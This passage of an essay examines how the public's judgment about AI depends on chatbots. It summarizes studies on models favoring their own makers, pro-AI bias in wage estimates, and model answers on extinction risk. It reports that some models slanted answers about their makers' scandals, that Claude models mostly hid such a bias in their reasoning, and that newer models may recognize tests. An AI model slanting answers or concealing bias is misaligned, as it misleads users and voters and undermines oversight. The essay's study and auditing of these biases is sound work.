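Some effects of AI meet these conditions. If a city replaces its telephone helpline with a chatbot that gives wrong answers, residents will find out within weeks, and the city can rehire the staff. The conditions fail for slower changes. If wages fall over ten years, voters may blame AI, trade or the government, and economists may disagree about the cause. The conditions also fail for a disaster that nobody could undo. In those cases the public has to rely on forecasts, which have the weaknesses described above.

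A country can make more decisions reversible, for example by licensing a system for two years instead of permanently, or by keeping enough trained staff to take back work from an AI system. Voters then need less foresight, since a wrong choice does less harm. They still need reliable information about what went wrong, and they increasingly get it from AI systems.

### Learning about AI from AI

People can learn, and informed discussion changes their opinions, but what they learn depends on their sources. About four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information and 13 percent use them for news, according to Pew Research Center (2026). If people learn about AI companies from those companies' products, the public's judgment depends on the systems the public is supposed to control.

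Some chatbots do favor their makers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. Other AI models rated how favorable each answer was. The researchers then tested whether a company's models were kinder to its own scandals than one would expect from how they treated other companies and how other models treated the same stories. On a scale where 0 means no favoritism and 1 means complete favoritism, the results were:

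| Company | Favoritism toward itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Google, Meta, Alibaba | no clear effect |

Finke and Casper registered this analysis in advance and found no sign in their checks that the AI judges favored their own makers. They could not tell whether companies had deliberately trained the bias into their models. For all four companies with a clear effect, the newest model showed the least favoritism. This may be progress, or newer models may be better at recognizing a test.

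The bias can affect answers to questions about AI in general. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, showed models a tweet criticizing language models and asked how likely it was that any company would reach artificial general intelligence with such models. The tweet tagged one company, which should make no difference to the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the tweet tagged Anthropic, and mostly didn't disclose the bias in their reasoning. On a similar question about whether investment in AI is a bubble, OpenAI's models showed no bias and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank companies, because they developed most of their tests on Claude.

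A small shift in one direction can decide a close vote, and ChatGPT alone reaches 44 percent of American adults. Voters can guard against this kind of bias fairly easily by asking a competitor's chatbot, since each one favors a different company.

Asking another company's chatbot does not help if all chatbots have the same bias. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, had 11 models estimate salaries from American labor records. The models overestimated pay by 11 percent for AI jobs and by 3.5 percent for closely matched other jobs. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about 10 percent, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7 percent more. All 11 models overestimated pay more for AI jobs than for other jobs. If voters asked chatbots whether to spend public money on AI courses or nursing courses, every chatbot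 might therefore exaggerate the value of the AI courses.

Language models can also be biased about whether to hand decisions to machines. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but tended to choose the algorithm when they had to delegate a prediction, even if the human experts had done better. Smaller models were more prone to this. The main results date from mid-2024, so they may not describe current systems. If the pattern persists, a citizen who asks a chatbot whether to trust human experts or an algorithm would get a different answer from one who asks it to choose between them.

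### What chatbots answer about the risk of disaster

The most important question for control may be how dangerous AI is. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, a question that 1,321 AI researchers had already answered.

| | Median | Middle 90 percent of answers |
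|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 5% | 0% to 70% |
| AI models | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

Nobody knows the correct answer, so we can't conclude from the results that the models misjudge the risk. There is also no sign that companies have trained their models to play it down, since the models' median is twice the researchers'. But the models' answers don't reflect how much people disagree. Someone who asked five researchers could easily hear both "almost none" and "more than half", while someone who asked five chatbots would probably hear five numbers near 10 percent and might take this for a consensus. Kauk thinks the models' answers are not independent judgments and probably echo what people have written, including published surveys of experts.

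The models' answers also mostly agreed on the cause, with 88 percent giving loss of control over AI and almost none giving malicious use or accidents inside organizations. A public that followed these answers would prepare mainly for one kind of disaster, and if the answers were wrong, most voters would be wrong too. Kauk estimates that a typical model's answer rises from 7 percent for the cheapest models to 13 percent for the most expensive, so people who pay for better systems may hear a more worrying figure.

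### Whether the circle can be broken

Depending on AI for information about AI would be less of a problem if the information were good, and AI systems have become good forecasters. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* also cites an FRI analysis from July that suggested AI systems had caught up with superforecasters. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. A team of all 274 systems finished 12 points per question behind the professionals, so it matters which systems people consult. If voters and experts both expect too little progress, a system with a good record could correct them.

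These competitions mostly test ordinary forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when FRI tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, they did significantly worse. They have probably improved since, but the people the blog's writer consulted still thought they were worse than top superforecasters. So AI systems have the weakest record on conditional forecasts, the kind voters most need.

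Outsiders can also test chatbots without trusting them. Betley and colleagues asked the same question with different company names, a method that reveals favoritism even if nobody knows the right answer. A public agency could run such tests on every new model and publish the results. The test would miss a bias that is the same whichever company the question names, such as the inflated value of AI jobs. Trabelsi and colleagues could detect that bias only because the government had collected wage records that did not come from a chatbot. No such record exists for the probability of a disaster, and a voter who wants to know how divided the experts are has to read the experts' own views.
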